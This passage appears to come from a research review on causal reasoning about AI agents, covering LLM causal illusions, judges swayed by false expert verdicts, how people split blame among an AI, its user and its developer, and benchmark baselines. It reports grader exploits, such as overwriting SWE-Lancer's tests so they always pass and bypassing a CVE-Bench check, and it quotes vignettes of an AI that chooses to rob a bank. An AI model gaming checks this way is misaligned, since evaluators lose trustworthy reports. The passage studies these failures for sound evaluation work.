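Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave three models the psychologists' test of null contingency, using 1,000 sets of 20 to 100 patients. The models read each set as a list and rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 (non-effective) to 100 (totally effective). Each model rated every set ten times.

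| Model | Mean rating | Standard deviation | Share of answers that were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 11.4 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 19.7 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 23.7 | 20.5% |

The correct answer was always 0. The models did no better when the illness and the treatment had invented names, so they weren't simply relying on what they had read about real drugs.

The experiment is weaker evidence of a causal illusion than it appears from these numbers. The prompt required the models to reply with only a number, so they couldn't write out a calculation. The one-sided scale is a problem here too, since two of the three means are below 50, the mean that random answers would give. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may avoid extreme values. The order of the cases may also have mattered, because the example they print begins with 13 patients in a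 row who took the medicine and recovered. Every treatment in the test was useless, so we can't tell whether the models would have rated effective treatments higher.

The same three models made milder errors on a different task. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of this work, had them write news headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about spurious correlations. GPT-4o mini made a causal claim in 35.4% of its headlines, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 28.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 17.5%. A previous study found this kind of exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people. The size of the error thus depends heavily on the task. The ratings in the table are also a poor guide to how current judges perform, because all three models date from 2024 and a judge today would normally reason in writing before giving a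 verdict.

### When a model knows the outcome

Toubia and colleagues also asked a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, the physician question. They had it answer as each of their participants, using that person's answers to other questions. These simulated participants all approved of the operation, and the outcome made no significant difference to their ratings. This is not good evidence that the model is free of outcome bias, because its ratings were all near the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference. Its answers may also have been unusually favorable to medicine. About 45% of people refused a vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death but prevents a flu with a 10% risk, compared with 4% of the simulated participants.

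Research on *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it, points the other way. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, cites 2024 work by Almeida and colleagues that repeated a study of hindsight in judgements of legal responsibility and found much larger effects in language models than in people. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) separates a model's forecast before the outcome from its later reconstruction of that forecast, with and without an instruction to ignore what happened. This design could help locate such an effect. The equivalent test for an overseer would be to show it the same logged decision twice, once with the outcome and once without, and compare its ratings.

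Nakayashiki's experiment comes close to this, but it measures a model's next choice instead of its rating of the last one. Some AI agents write down lessons after each run and read them before later ones. If an agent makes a good decision and fails by chance, it may write a lesson that wrongly recommends a different choice next time. Nakayashiki created 256 simulated tasks, each with two tools and a log of their past performance. The better tool had succeeded in 80 to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50 to 70%. A model read about a run that used one of the tools and wrote a lesson from it. The experimenter had assigned the run's outcome. A new session of the same model then received the log, the result of the previous run and the lesson, and chose a tool.

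One more failure should make almost no difference to that choice. If a tool has succeeded in 204 of 240 runs, another failure lowers its success rate from 85.0% to 84.6%. Yet across 11 current models, a session that had read a lesson about a chance failure of the better tool chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. With an irrelevant note in place of the lesson, the figure was 0.4%, although the session still knew about the failure. After a success of the better tool, it was 0.1% with either the matching lesson or the irrelevant note. The main estimate is a difference between differences:

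(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

Subtracting the second bracket removes the effect of just knowing about the failure. The remaining 11.2 points come from the lesson, which gave the session no new information about the tools.

Some of these switches may have been reasonable, because a recent failure can be a sign that a tool is currently broken, and nothing in the session showed that the lesson came from the same single run. The effect was 4.2 points in the half of the tasks whose log stated that failures were independent one-off events, and 18.1 points in the half whose log didn't mention independence. The 4.2-point figure is therefore a better estimate of clear errors.

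Results also varied widely between models. After a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Each model read lessons it had written itself, so we can't tell whether the weaker models wrote worse lessons or followed them too readily.

In this setting, lucky successes were less likely than unlucky failures to mislead a model. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models chose it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note.

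Nakayashiki tried two remedies. One was to tell the model, before it wrote the lesson, to judge the decision by what was known beforehand and not to treat a single outcome as evidence about it. This lowered the rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. The other was to use the same instructions after successes as after failures and invite the model to state that nothing needed to change, which lowered the rate to 3.1%. Neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4, whose rate stayed between 15% and 18%. The experiment used artificial tasks and a single lesson at a time, so these percentages don't estimate how often deployed agents make this mistake.

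### Judges that can check for themselves

Some judges can run code or query a database to verify an agent's work instead of only reading about it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether this protects them from a false report about the result. Four models judged each agent run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the procedure with an added sentence claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

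The false report overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task. In one example, a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database as requested, but still marked the run as a failure. Even a casual remark by someone who admitted they had only skimmed the run reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. Some verdicts would presumably have changed on a second attempt without any false report, since a majority of three reduces random variation but doesn't eliminate it.

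Investigating for longer did not reliably help. In longer investigations, reversals were somewhat more common for the two Claude models in the experiment and less common for the two open-weight models. Brown and colleagues had another language model compare the judges' behaviour with and without the false report. It classified 67% of the harmful reversals by one Claude model and 75% of those by the other as cases where the judge had written down the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. In four of the five sets of tasks, false reports of failure did more damage than false reports of success.

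The false report in this experiment was someone's verdict, not an observed outcome. An expert's verdict is normally useful evidence, and a judge that always ignored it would make other mistakes. But these judges gave the false verdict more weight than facts they had just checked. An overseer who asks a judge to review a run after a complaint may get a similar result if the request mentions that the agent failed. Omitting any mention of failure, at least for a first verdict, has little downside.

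Evaluators can also confuse frequency with contingency when they test the judge itself, by treating how often it flags faulty runs as a measure of how much its flags depend on the faults. The usual test inserts faults into correct runs and reports the share of faulty runs that the judge flags. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, ran this test with 400 runs from a simulated support desk. The judge was a fairly small model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged 84% of the runs in which the fault had spoiled the result, but also about 45% of the original versions of those runs, so the fault raised the probability of a flag by only 39 percentage points. When the fault had left the result intact, the judge flagged 45% of the faulty runs and about 40% of the originals, a difference of 5 points.

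Four types of fault did not change the final reply, so the judge could not detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type, because it flagged many runs whether or not they contained a fault. Mohammadi recommends that evaluators report the difference between the flag rates with and without the fault, which is the ΔP of the fault on the judge's verdict.

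## How people divide causation between an AI system, its user and its developer

The experiments described so far mostly had one candidate cause, such as a drug or a button press. When an AI agent does harm, the user who instructed it and the developer who released it have usually contributed too. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on how people choose among these three.

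Participants read a short invented story, or vignette. In the basic version, Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". He doesn't mention breaking the law, but the AI chooses hacking as the best method and robs hundreds of accounts at a bank. Participants then rated each party from 0 to 100 on four questions: how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved, how well it could foresee the outcome, and how likely the losses would have been without it. A low number on the last question, the counterfactual rating, means that participants saw the party as necessary for the losses.

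Each party had its own scale, so the ratings did not have to add up to 100. This is the right design for measuring causation. If the robbery needed both the request and the AI, removing either would have prevented it, so there is no correct way to split the causation into percentages.

In the first experiment, with 50 people, the mean causality rating was 80.4 for the AI and 42.2 for Brown. Participants also blamed the AI more (78.4 versus 45.0) and thought it better able to foresee the losses (67.9 versus 38.1). They rated the losses less likely without the AI (16.1) than without Brown (38.3), so they judged the AI more necessary to the losses as well as more causal.

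### Who chose the hacking

The second experiment had three versions, each with a little over 50 readers. In the low-agency version, Brown orders the AI to hack the bank. In the medium-agency version, he asks only for money, as before. In the high-agency version, he only mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI decides by itself to seek influence and rob the bank for that purpose.

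| AI agency | Causality: Brown | Causality: AI | Likelihood without Brown | Likelihood without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82.0 | 62.2 | 24.0 | 21.8 |
| Medium | 50.9 | 79.5 | 41.0 | 19.0 |
| High | 48.0 | 78.1 | 48.3 | 29.1 |

When Brown ordered the hacking, participants rated him about 20 points more causal than the AI (95% interval about 10 to 30). Their counterfactual ratings, which measured how much the robbery depended on each party, differed by only 2 points (about −6 to 11). People's judgments of what caused an outcome therefore depend on more than how necessary they think each party was.

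Both counterfactual ratings were near the bottom of the scale, which left little room for a difference. The fourth experiment, which added the AI's developer, makes it hard to explain the result that way. In its low-agency version, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the medium-agency version, the developer had not tested the AI properly, and Brown went shopping while it worked unsupervised. About 80 people read each version.

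| | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low agency: causality | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| Low agency: likelihood without this party | 58.8 | 23.8 | 28.7 |
| Medium agency: causality | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| Medium agency: likelihood without this party | 57.4 | 18.7 | 27.5 |

When the AI system had low agency, Brown had the highest causality rating of the three, although his lead over the developer was not quite significant. Participants also considered him by far the least necessary. His counterfactual rating rose to 58.8, from 24.0 in the low-agency version without a developer, while his causality rating barely changed. Perhaps participants thought that with such a system on the market, somebody else would have used it to rob a bank. If so, they were judging how likely any such robbery was, rather than this one, and the question allows both readings.

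Carro and Lagnado conclude that the developer's presence made Brown seem less of a cause in the medium-agency version, because his rating fell from 50.9 to 38.1. But the two stories also differed in another way, since only the one without the developer mentioned Brown's political campaign. The story in the first experiment didn't mention the campaign either, and Brown's rating there was 42.2. The drop from 42.2 to 38.1 is about 4 points, well within sampling error.

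The developer's rating was more stable, staying close to 80 whether the developer had ignored a warning or failed to look for one. Carro and Lagnado contrast this with the "responsibility gap", the worry among philosophers that nobody may be responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous AI does. People evidently do hold the developer responsible, but their ratings can't settle the philosophers' question of whether anyone deserves to be held responsible.

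### Swapping the roles and splitting the AI

Carro and Lagnado reversed the story to test whether the parties' roles alone explained the ratings. When an AI told Brown to hack the bank and he did it, participants rated Brown at 84.4 for causality and the AI at 56.3. The human therefore received a much higher causality rating than the AI whether he gave the criminal order or carried it out. Again, the counterfactual ratings hardly differed (29.3 and 30.8).

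When the AI told Brown only to make money and he chose the hacking, participants' causal ratings were 92.7 for Brown and 27.4 for the AI. In the original medium-agency story, where the AI chose the hacking, the ratings were 79.5 for the AI and 50.9 for Brown. Participants thus saw whoever chose the crime as the main cause, but the gap between the ratings was larger when the human chose it. According to Carro and Lagnado, earlier work by Stuart and Kneer similarly found that people blame a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision.

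The fifth experiment divided the AI into a language model, which planned the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out. In the medium-agency story, participants judged the tool somewhat more causal than the model (78.4 against 68.7), even though the model had directed the tool to hack the accounts. In the low-agency story, the two ratings were close (56.7 and 51.8).

Describing the parts also lowered Brown's causality rating with medium agency from 42.2 in the first experiment to 25.0, a fall too large for the missing campaign to explain. Participants did not consider him less necessary than before (31.4, compared with 38.3). Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over however many parties they read about. If so, an incident report that lists an agent's components one by one might make the user seem less of a cause, even though his part in the events is the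 same.

### Nearness, rule-breaking, intention and autonomy

People often pick out the event nearest to an outcome as its cause. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024) had one agent instruct another to do something harmful, and participants judged the agent who carried out the instruction more causal and more blameworthy. Nearness may also explain the gap between the agentic tool and the language model, but it can't explain why Brown ranked above an AI he had ordered to hack the bank, because the AI was still nearer to the theft.

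People also tend to single out whoever broke a rule. This fits the first experiment, where Brown made an innocent request and the AI committed a crime, and the high ratings for a careless developer. But when agency was low, Brown and the AI both broke the law and still got different ratings.

Intention explains the ratings better. The AI deliberately chose the crime in the medium- and high-agency stories, and Brown chose it when the AI had low agency. But when the AI ordered Brown to hack the bank, participants rated Brown much higher than the AI, although both wanted the money stolen. They also rated the developer, who wanted no robbery, higher than the AI that carried one out on Brown's orders.

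Carro and Lagnado therefore lean towards autonomy as the explanation. A person who receives a criminal order can refuse it, whereas participants may have seen an AI under orders as a mechanism that passes on the user's decision. This would explain why the human received the higher rating in both low-agency stories. But it would also mean that an AI that chooses its own goal should be rated higher than one that chooses only the means, and the ratings did not increase (79.5 with medium agency, 78.1 with high). Carro and Lagnado also did not ask participants to rate how autonomous the AI was. In the first experiment, 20% of the written explanations mentioned autonomy, 26% intent or foreseeability, and 18% a broken norm.

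An experiment that varied little besides the description of autonomy suggests that autonomy alone has a small effect on how people assign responsibility. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) gave 3,315 people in the United States a story in which an AI, robot or human caused harm in medicine or war. The agent was either "supervised by a human" or "completely autonomous". Autonomy raised ratings of responsibility and deserved punishment, but it accounted for only about 1% of the variance. Furlough, Stokes and Gillan found a stronger effect, according to NC State. Their participants usually blamed the robot when told that it was autonomous and that a human was only monitoring it. Participants could also infer from this description that the human did not choose the action. Who chose the harmful act may matter more than how autonomous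 the system is in general.

The wording of the vignettes makes these explanations harder to separate. Moving from medium to low agency changes who chose the crime, who intended it, who broke the law and how free the AI was, all at once. Brown is also "a malicious user" in the low-agency story, and the AI is "rogue" in its reversed counterpart, while neither word appears in the medium-agency stories.

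Part of the pattern also follows from ordinary causal reasoning. Suppose an AI robs a bank after 9 in 10 orders to do so and after 1 in 10,000 requests to make money, but never without a request. The order raises the probability of a robbery by 0.9 (ΔP = 0.9), and the innocent request raises it by 0.0001. In either case, the robbery would not have happened without the user. Someone who takes "cause" to mean "makes such outcomes likely" will rightly rate Brown higher as a cause when he gave the order. But this reading doesn't explain why he outranked the AI, because replacing the AI with one that refuses such orders would also lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.

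### When a system seems intelligent

Calling a device intelligent can change how responsible people think it is for an outcome, even if its role stays the same. In Longin, Bahrami and Deroy's *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023), a driver reaches a junction in poor visibility as another car approaches. An AI assistant that warns the driver, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, is either on or off. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated the assistant 47 points more responsible for a crash when it was on, and the driver 28 points less. Ratings of causality followed the same pattern. Participants nevertheless described the assistant as a tool.

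When a mechanical warning system replaced the AI, participants did not shift responsibility from the driver to the device. The ratings for both moved slightly in the same direction, and neither change was significant in the main analysis. Longin and colleagues tested the mechanical system in a separate study, so participants were not randomly assigned between the two devices. That study was also smaller, with 194 people compared with 746. The contrast is still large, given that the two devices do much the same job.

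Participants gave the AI far more responsibility when the driver avoided the crash than when he didn't, a difference of 86 points. Longin and colleagues call this an outcome bias, but it may be sound causal reasoning, since a warning helps to prevent a crash if the driver heeds it but doesn't cause a crash just by failing to prevent it.

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested whether people blame an AI more when it seems to have a mind. In one experiment, 163 people read about an AI that had put high-status staff first in the queue for vaccines or had censored important news. Some read a version in which the AI had a name, a height, a dog and a favourite film. They rated the AI's fault at 3.03 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 among the rest. They also rated the company's fault higher (6.04 against 5.63), but that difference was not significant.

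In another experiment, 101 people divided 100% of the responsibility among five parties. Giving the AI a personality raised its share from 5.8% to 10.2% and lowered the company's from 29.5% to 23.2%, though both differences were only just significant in one-sided tests. Joo sees this as a possible sign of scapegoating, but because the shares had to add up to 100%, any increase in one party's share had to reduce another's. The separate ratings are therefore better evidence on whether people hold a company less responsible when its AI seems human, and they show no sign of this.

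Perceiving a mind can also have the opposite effect. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) had 48 people in Japan play ten rounds of a money game with a person, a robot and a computer. Players who asked for more earned 100 yen if their partner gave way and lost 10 yen if their partner also asked for more. Players who gave way earned 20 yen or nothing. Every partner asked for more in six of the ten rounds, in random order, whatever the participant did. The experimenters told participants that past players had averaged 500 yen, but always asking for more, the best fixed choice, would have earned only 340 yen (4 × 100 − 6 × 10).

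Participants then rated how much they and their partner had each caused the shortfall. The better they thought the robot could plan and think, the less they saw it as the cause relative to themselves (a correlation of −0.40). In Joo's stories, the AI had clearly done wrong, and having a mind made it a more suitable target for blame. In the game, the source of the failure was unclear, and participants may have assumed that a clever robot was unlikely to be at fault. Kawai and colleagues found no such significant correlation for the computer. Their data also can't show whether participants first formed a view of the robot's abilities or of what caused the shortfall.

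### Causal errors and judgements of responsibility

The book chapter *A Difference-Making Framework* points out that psychologists often treat responsibility as one concept, while philosophers of law and morality distinguish several. Whether some apparent errors are really errors depends on which concept people had in mind. A causal rating should change only when there is a change in what happens with the party or without it. A judgement of responsibility can also depend on what the party knew, what it wanted and what its duties were.

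Participants rated Brown as more of a cause than the AI in the low-agency stories, apparently because they held Brown more responsible. Those who expected the robbery to be about equally unlikely without Brown or without the AI had not misjudged the effect of removing either one. They used "cause" as people often do, to pick out who should answer for the result. An overseer who wants to know what to change should therefore ask what would have happened without each party, since a question about "the cause" may get an answer about fault.

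Some other patterns are harder to defend. If an AI-powered warning and a mechanical one give the driver the same information at the same moment, they make the same difference to the crash, so rating the AI as more causal is an error unless people assume the AI does something more. In the money game, the robot made the same mix of choices for everyone, in random order, so participants' impressions of its intelligence can't have reflected a real difference in how it played. The ratings also had no significant correlation with how much participants earned. A dog and a favourite film are irrelevant to what an AI did and to whether it is to blame. But Joo asked about fault and responsibility, so that result is not evidence of a causal error.

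According to Kawai and colleagues, Kim and Hinds (2006) found in *Who Should I Blame?* that people gave a robot more blame or credit for the result of a task when it behaved autonomously, even if that behaviour had not directly contributed to the task. Of the findings in this section, this one most resembles the causal illusions described earlier. If people take visible initiative as evidence of influence, an agent that does a lot without affecting the result will get too much credit for successes and too much blame for failures.

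### What vignettes leave out

Carro and Lagnado spelled out each party's contribution so that participants did not have to guess what had happened. In their stories, investigators have confirmed that the AI did the hacking, and the reader learns that it considered several options and decided on its own to hack. In the second experiment, Brown's earlier conversations with the AI also confirm his motive. The experiments therefore show how people assign causation when they know the facts.

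An overseer usually starts without these facts. A log may show that an agent opened a bank's login page after a user asked for money, but not whether the user's request, an instruction from the developer or text on a website led it there. The overseer also doesn't know whether the agent would have done the same for a different user, or whether another agent would have done so for this user. Participants could only guess at such things about an invented bank, and their average answers ranged from 20 to 60 out of 100. For a deployed agent, an overseer can often find out by running it again or comparing it with another agent.

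## Comparing outcomes with and without the agent's choices

Running a different agent on the same cases fills the empty "without" row of the four-cell table, but the overseer first has to choose which alternative to compare the agent with. Support agent A, for example, resolved 80 of 100 tickets. Suppose the company handles similar tickets in six other ways, assigning them at random to avoid confounding. The first result below is the 78 from the earlier example, and the others are invented.

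| In place of agent A | Resolved, of 100 | A's advantage | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent: the ticket goes to the ordinary queue | 78 | +2 | Does the company gain by using A? |
| An agent that holds the ticket and does nothing | 45 | +35 | Do A's actions help? |
| An agent that picks actions at random | 30 | +50 | Does it matter which actions A picks? |
| A fixed script that sends every customer the same help page | 70 | +10 | Does it help that A reads the ticket? |
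| Another model in the same software | 79 | +1 | Does it matter which model the company uses? |
| A human | 90 | −10 | Would a person have done better? |

All six differences are correct, although they range from −10 to +50. The first two rows are easy to mix up, but they differ because staff step in when a ticket sits in the ordinary queue and leave it alone while an agent holds it. An overseer who used the do-nothing agent to estimate what happens without any agent would therefore credit A with 33 resolutions that staff would have achieved anyway.

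Random actions did worse than no action because some of them were harmful, such as closing a ticket too early. This makes the random agent easy to beat, and how easy depends on the available tools. If the company added a tool for deleting accounts, the random agent would score lower, and A would look better by comparison even though it hadn't changed.

Sending everyone the same link, as the script does, would produce 25 points of A's 35-point advantage over doing nothing, which leaves 10 points for A's reading of the tickets.

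A one-point difference between two models is well within sampling error, so the company has no reason to switch. The model's choices may still affect the outcome, because two models can make the same consequential choice, just as two careful drivers would both brake for a child. A developer who shows that a competitor's agent would have done the same harm has shown that their own agent was ordinary, but not that its choice made no difference.

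### Scores that a do-nothing agent can match

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with automatic scoring. Nobody else is there to step in, so removing the agent usually gives the same result as having an agent that does nothing. Comparing the agent's score with that result takes very little effort, but it can change how the score looks.

The benchmark τ-bench tests customer-service agents on simulated requests to an airline and a retailer. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written company policy while it looks up and changes records in a database. An agent based on GPT-4o passed about 35% of the airline tasks. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried an agent that stopped without doing anything, and it passed 38% of them.

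The scoring program compares the final database with the one a correct agent would have left, and for some tasks it also checks the agent's replies for required text. When a customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should check the booking and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never opens the booking also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes.

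On the retail tasks, the do-nothing agent passed 6% and GPT-4o passed about 61%. ΔP, the GPT-4o agent's pass rate minus the do-nothing agent's, is therefore about −0.03 on the airline tasks and 0.55 on the retail tasks.

The GPT-4o agent may have achieved something on the airline tasks even though it scored lower than an agent that does nothing. The do-nothing agent passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks, and the GPT-4o agent passed 17 or 18 on average. If all the tasks it passed were among those 19, the GPT-4o agent never completed a request that required a change to the database. If none were, it completed more than half of the 31 requests that required a change, and mishandled every request it should have refused. An evaluator can't distinguish these cases from the overall scores, but can do so from the results for individual tasks. Doing nothing produces the same result every time, so the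 evaluator knows which tasks an agent can pass only by acting, and can report the two groups separately.

Many later models also scored below the do-nothing agent's 38%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives results on the 50 airline tasks for 14 models and settings, including 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 30% for GPT-5 and 10% for DeepSeek R1. R1 passed 5 tasks, so it failed at least 14 of the 19 that the do-nothing agent passes. Unless the software around the model broke down or the answer key was wrong, R1 failed those tasks because it chose to change bookings that it should have left alone.

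Several groups have since repaired the tasks. *SABER* (2025) describes airline tasks with contradictory booking policies and retail tasks with instructions for the agent to charge "the credit card" when the customer had several. The same group released a corrected version called τ-Bench Verified. The Princeton team that runs the HAL leaderboard now lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks on its page for *τ-bench (airline, original)*. It offers the other 26 separately as *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. In March 2026, Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, released a new version called *𝜏³-Bench*, with corrected airline, retail and telecom tasks and stricter scoring.

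Most of the faults that these groups describe lower scores instead of inflating them, because a competent agent fails when an answer key is wrong or a request is ambiguous. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that the average share of airline tasks that a model passed five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when the researchers kept only the validated tasks. But correcting the answer keys does not stop a do-nothing agent from passing a task in which the right outcome is an unchanged database. Sierra's announcement includes no do-nothing score for the revised tasks, so it doesn't establish that the stricter scoring solves this problem.

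One solution is to check that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer why it was refusing. Another is to make refusing harder. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* also examined 13 tasks in which the customer pushes the agent to break the policy. Models with equal scores on the ordinary measure behaved very differently on these tasks. A refusal is better evidence of a model's judgement when other models give in under the same pressure.

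Zhu and colleagues found other benchmarks where an agent could score without doing the work. SWE-Lancer, a test of programming ability, kept its grading tests in a password-protected archive whose contents anyone could overwrite without the password. An agent could score 100% by replacing them with a test that always passes. In CVE-Bench, which tests hacking, one task was to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The grader only checked whether something had contacted the server, so an agent could pass by contacting it directly instead of making the application do so. Success rates fell by 10% after Zhu and colleagues blocked this route.

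Zhu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark report results for a trivial agent and for a non-AI baseline such as human experts. SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench and OSWorld all lacked results for a trivial agent, and only BIRD, Cybench and OSWorld had a non-AI baseline. On BIRD, which tests whether a system can turn questions into database queries, Zhu and colleagues found that a trivial agent that does nothing scores 0%, while a human expert scores about 93%. These two scores make the top system's 74.9% easier to interpret, although BIRD's answer key contains errors.

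### Playing without looking

Researchers who trained agents on video games had faced a related problem years earlier. In the Arcade Learning Environment, an agent plays Atari 2600 games, generally seeing only the screen. The original console had no source of randomness, so each game starts in the same state and the same joystick movements always have the same result. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that an agent can therefore score highly by memorising one good sequence of actions. This is called an open-loop policy, because nothing the agent sees affects what it does next.

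Comparing an agent with one that does nothing would not reveal that the agent ignores the screen. Its actions do produce the score, so ΔP would be large. A more natural test is to compare its score with that of a script that replays its actions without looking at the screen. This comparison is informative only when the game can unfold differently from one run to the next. In a game with no randomness, the replay earns exactly the same score as the original run, even if the agent was watching closely and responding to everything.

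Machado and colleagues recommend *sticky actions*, a form of randomness in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Suppose this happens at 25% of steps, and a memorised sequence requires the action to change at 20 steps. The chance that all 20 changes occur on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. After the first delayed change, the memorised sequence continues without adjusting, whereas an agent that watches the screen has a chance to recover.

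Agents that use software face the same issue when a test resets to an identical state for every run. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers freeze the test environment when they release a benchmark, so that others can reproduce the results. Developers can do this and still use sticky actions and similar measures if they freeze a large set of random variations instead of a single one.

### What developers believed and what a trial measured

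People who work with an AI system every day often judge its effect without formally comparing results with and without it. METR tested such judgements in a randomised trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with the Claude models of early 2025. Each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers could not explain the result.

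The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 39% longer. Before they started, they had predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%.

The developers did roughly half of the tasks without AI, so they had plenty of evidence about working that way. Their error therefore resembles that of the participants who estimated both probabilities of a shock almost correctly but still thought the light caused shocks. However, no two tasks were alike, which makes them hard to compare from memory, and a task may feel shorter when an AI does the tedious parts.

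The measured 19% slowdown also has limits. The trial compared tasks on which developers were allowed to use AI with tasks on which they weren't, so the first group includes some on which they made little use of it. The sample was small, the developers knew their code unusually well, and the tools are now old. METR's 2026 follow-up, described earlier, suggested time savings instead, though on very weak data. The slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools. The gap of almost 40 points between what the developers believed and what METR measured is harder to dismiss, because improvements in the tools don't make self-reports about them more reliable.

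### How much any choice could have mattered

Each of these comparisons is between an agent and one alternative. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) compares the agent with the best and worst of all the alternatives. The paper represents the situation as a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states of the world, the agent's available actions, and the probability of each next state after each action.

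Let P_π(*s*) be the probability that the outcome eventually occurs if the agent is in state *s* and follows its policy π. Let P_max(*s*) and P_min(*s*) be the highest and lowest values of this probability over a set of allowed policies, Π. The *scope of agency* is

σ(*s*) = P_max(*s*) − P_min(*s*)

and the *intention quotient* is

ρ(*s*) = (P_π(*s*) − P_min(*s*)) / (P_max(*s*) − P_min(*s*))

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis, calls the first measure agency. It is the largest ΔP between any two policies in Π, so it puts an upper bound on the influence of the agent's choices before an evaluator chooses which policies to compare. The intention quotient places the agent's policy on a scale from 0, if it makes the outcome as unlikely as possible, to 1, if it makes the outcome as likely as possible. "Intention" here means only the state of the world that an agent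 plans towards.

Suppose an agent takes over a failing server. The probability of a crash is 0.88 under the best available policy, 0.92 under the worst and 0.91 under the agent's own. Agency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04, and the intention quotient is (0.91 − 0.88)/0.04 = 0.75. Even the best policy would have made a crash only 3 percentage points less likely. The quotient is also sensitive to small errors, and would fall to 0.50 if the true probability under the agent's policy were 0.90. Now suppose the probabilities for a healthier server are 0.10 under the best policy, 0.90 under the worst and 0.70 under the agent's. The quotient is again 0.75, but this agent has made a crash 60 percentage points more likely than the best policy would have.

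A run passes through many states. Cano Córdoba and colleagues define the agency of a run as the average over its states, and its intention quotient as an average weighted by agency:

ρ(run) = Σ σ(*s*) ρ(*s*) / Σ σ(*s*)

Moments when the agent could do little have almost no effect on the quotient. The analyst sets thresholds in advance, and the method gives no verdict if agency is too low or the quotient falls in the middle.

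### A test with a simulated car

Cano Córdoba and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car that hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk. A parked truck had blocked the car's view, and the road was slippery. The car could accelerate, brake or coast, and the pedestrian moved randomly but tended to avoid the car. The researchers required an agency of at least 0.5. They treated a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence that the car had acted to bring about the collision, and one of 0.25 or less as evidence that it had not.

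For the original accident, the quotient was 0.73 but agency was only 0.18, so there was no verdict. The researchers then generated similar scenarios that also ended in a collision. They varied where the road was slippery, how slippery it was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there, then averaged the results. They did this for three driving policies, which were hard to tell apart in the original accident.

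| Driving policy | Scenarios analysed | Intention quotient | Agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| 2 | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | None |
| 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The extra scenarios show what each policy tends to do when it has more control. They don't increase the car's control in the original accident, where its agency remains 0.18. Policy 1 seems to steer towards collisions in general, but on that slippery road, with the truck in the way, a much better driver might well have hit the pedestrian too. A court might care about both facts. The first is a reason to replace the policy, and the second is a reason to move the truck.

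The results also depend on which policies the analyst allows, so the analyst still has to decide which alternatives are reasonable, as with any other contrast. Cano Córdoba and colleagues excluded any policy that stops the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because comparing the car with one that barely moves would be unfair. If they had allowed the car to park well before the crosswalk, the lowest probability of a collision would have been close to zero and agency would have been higher.

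### When nobody has a model of the environment

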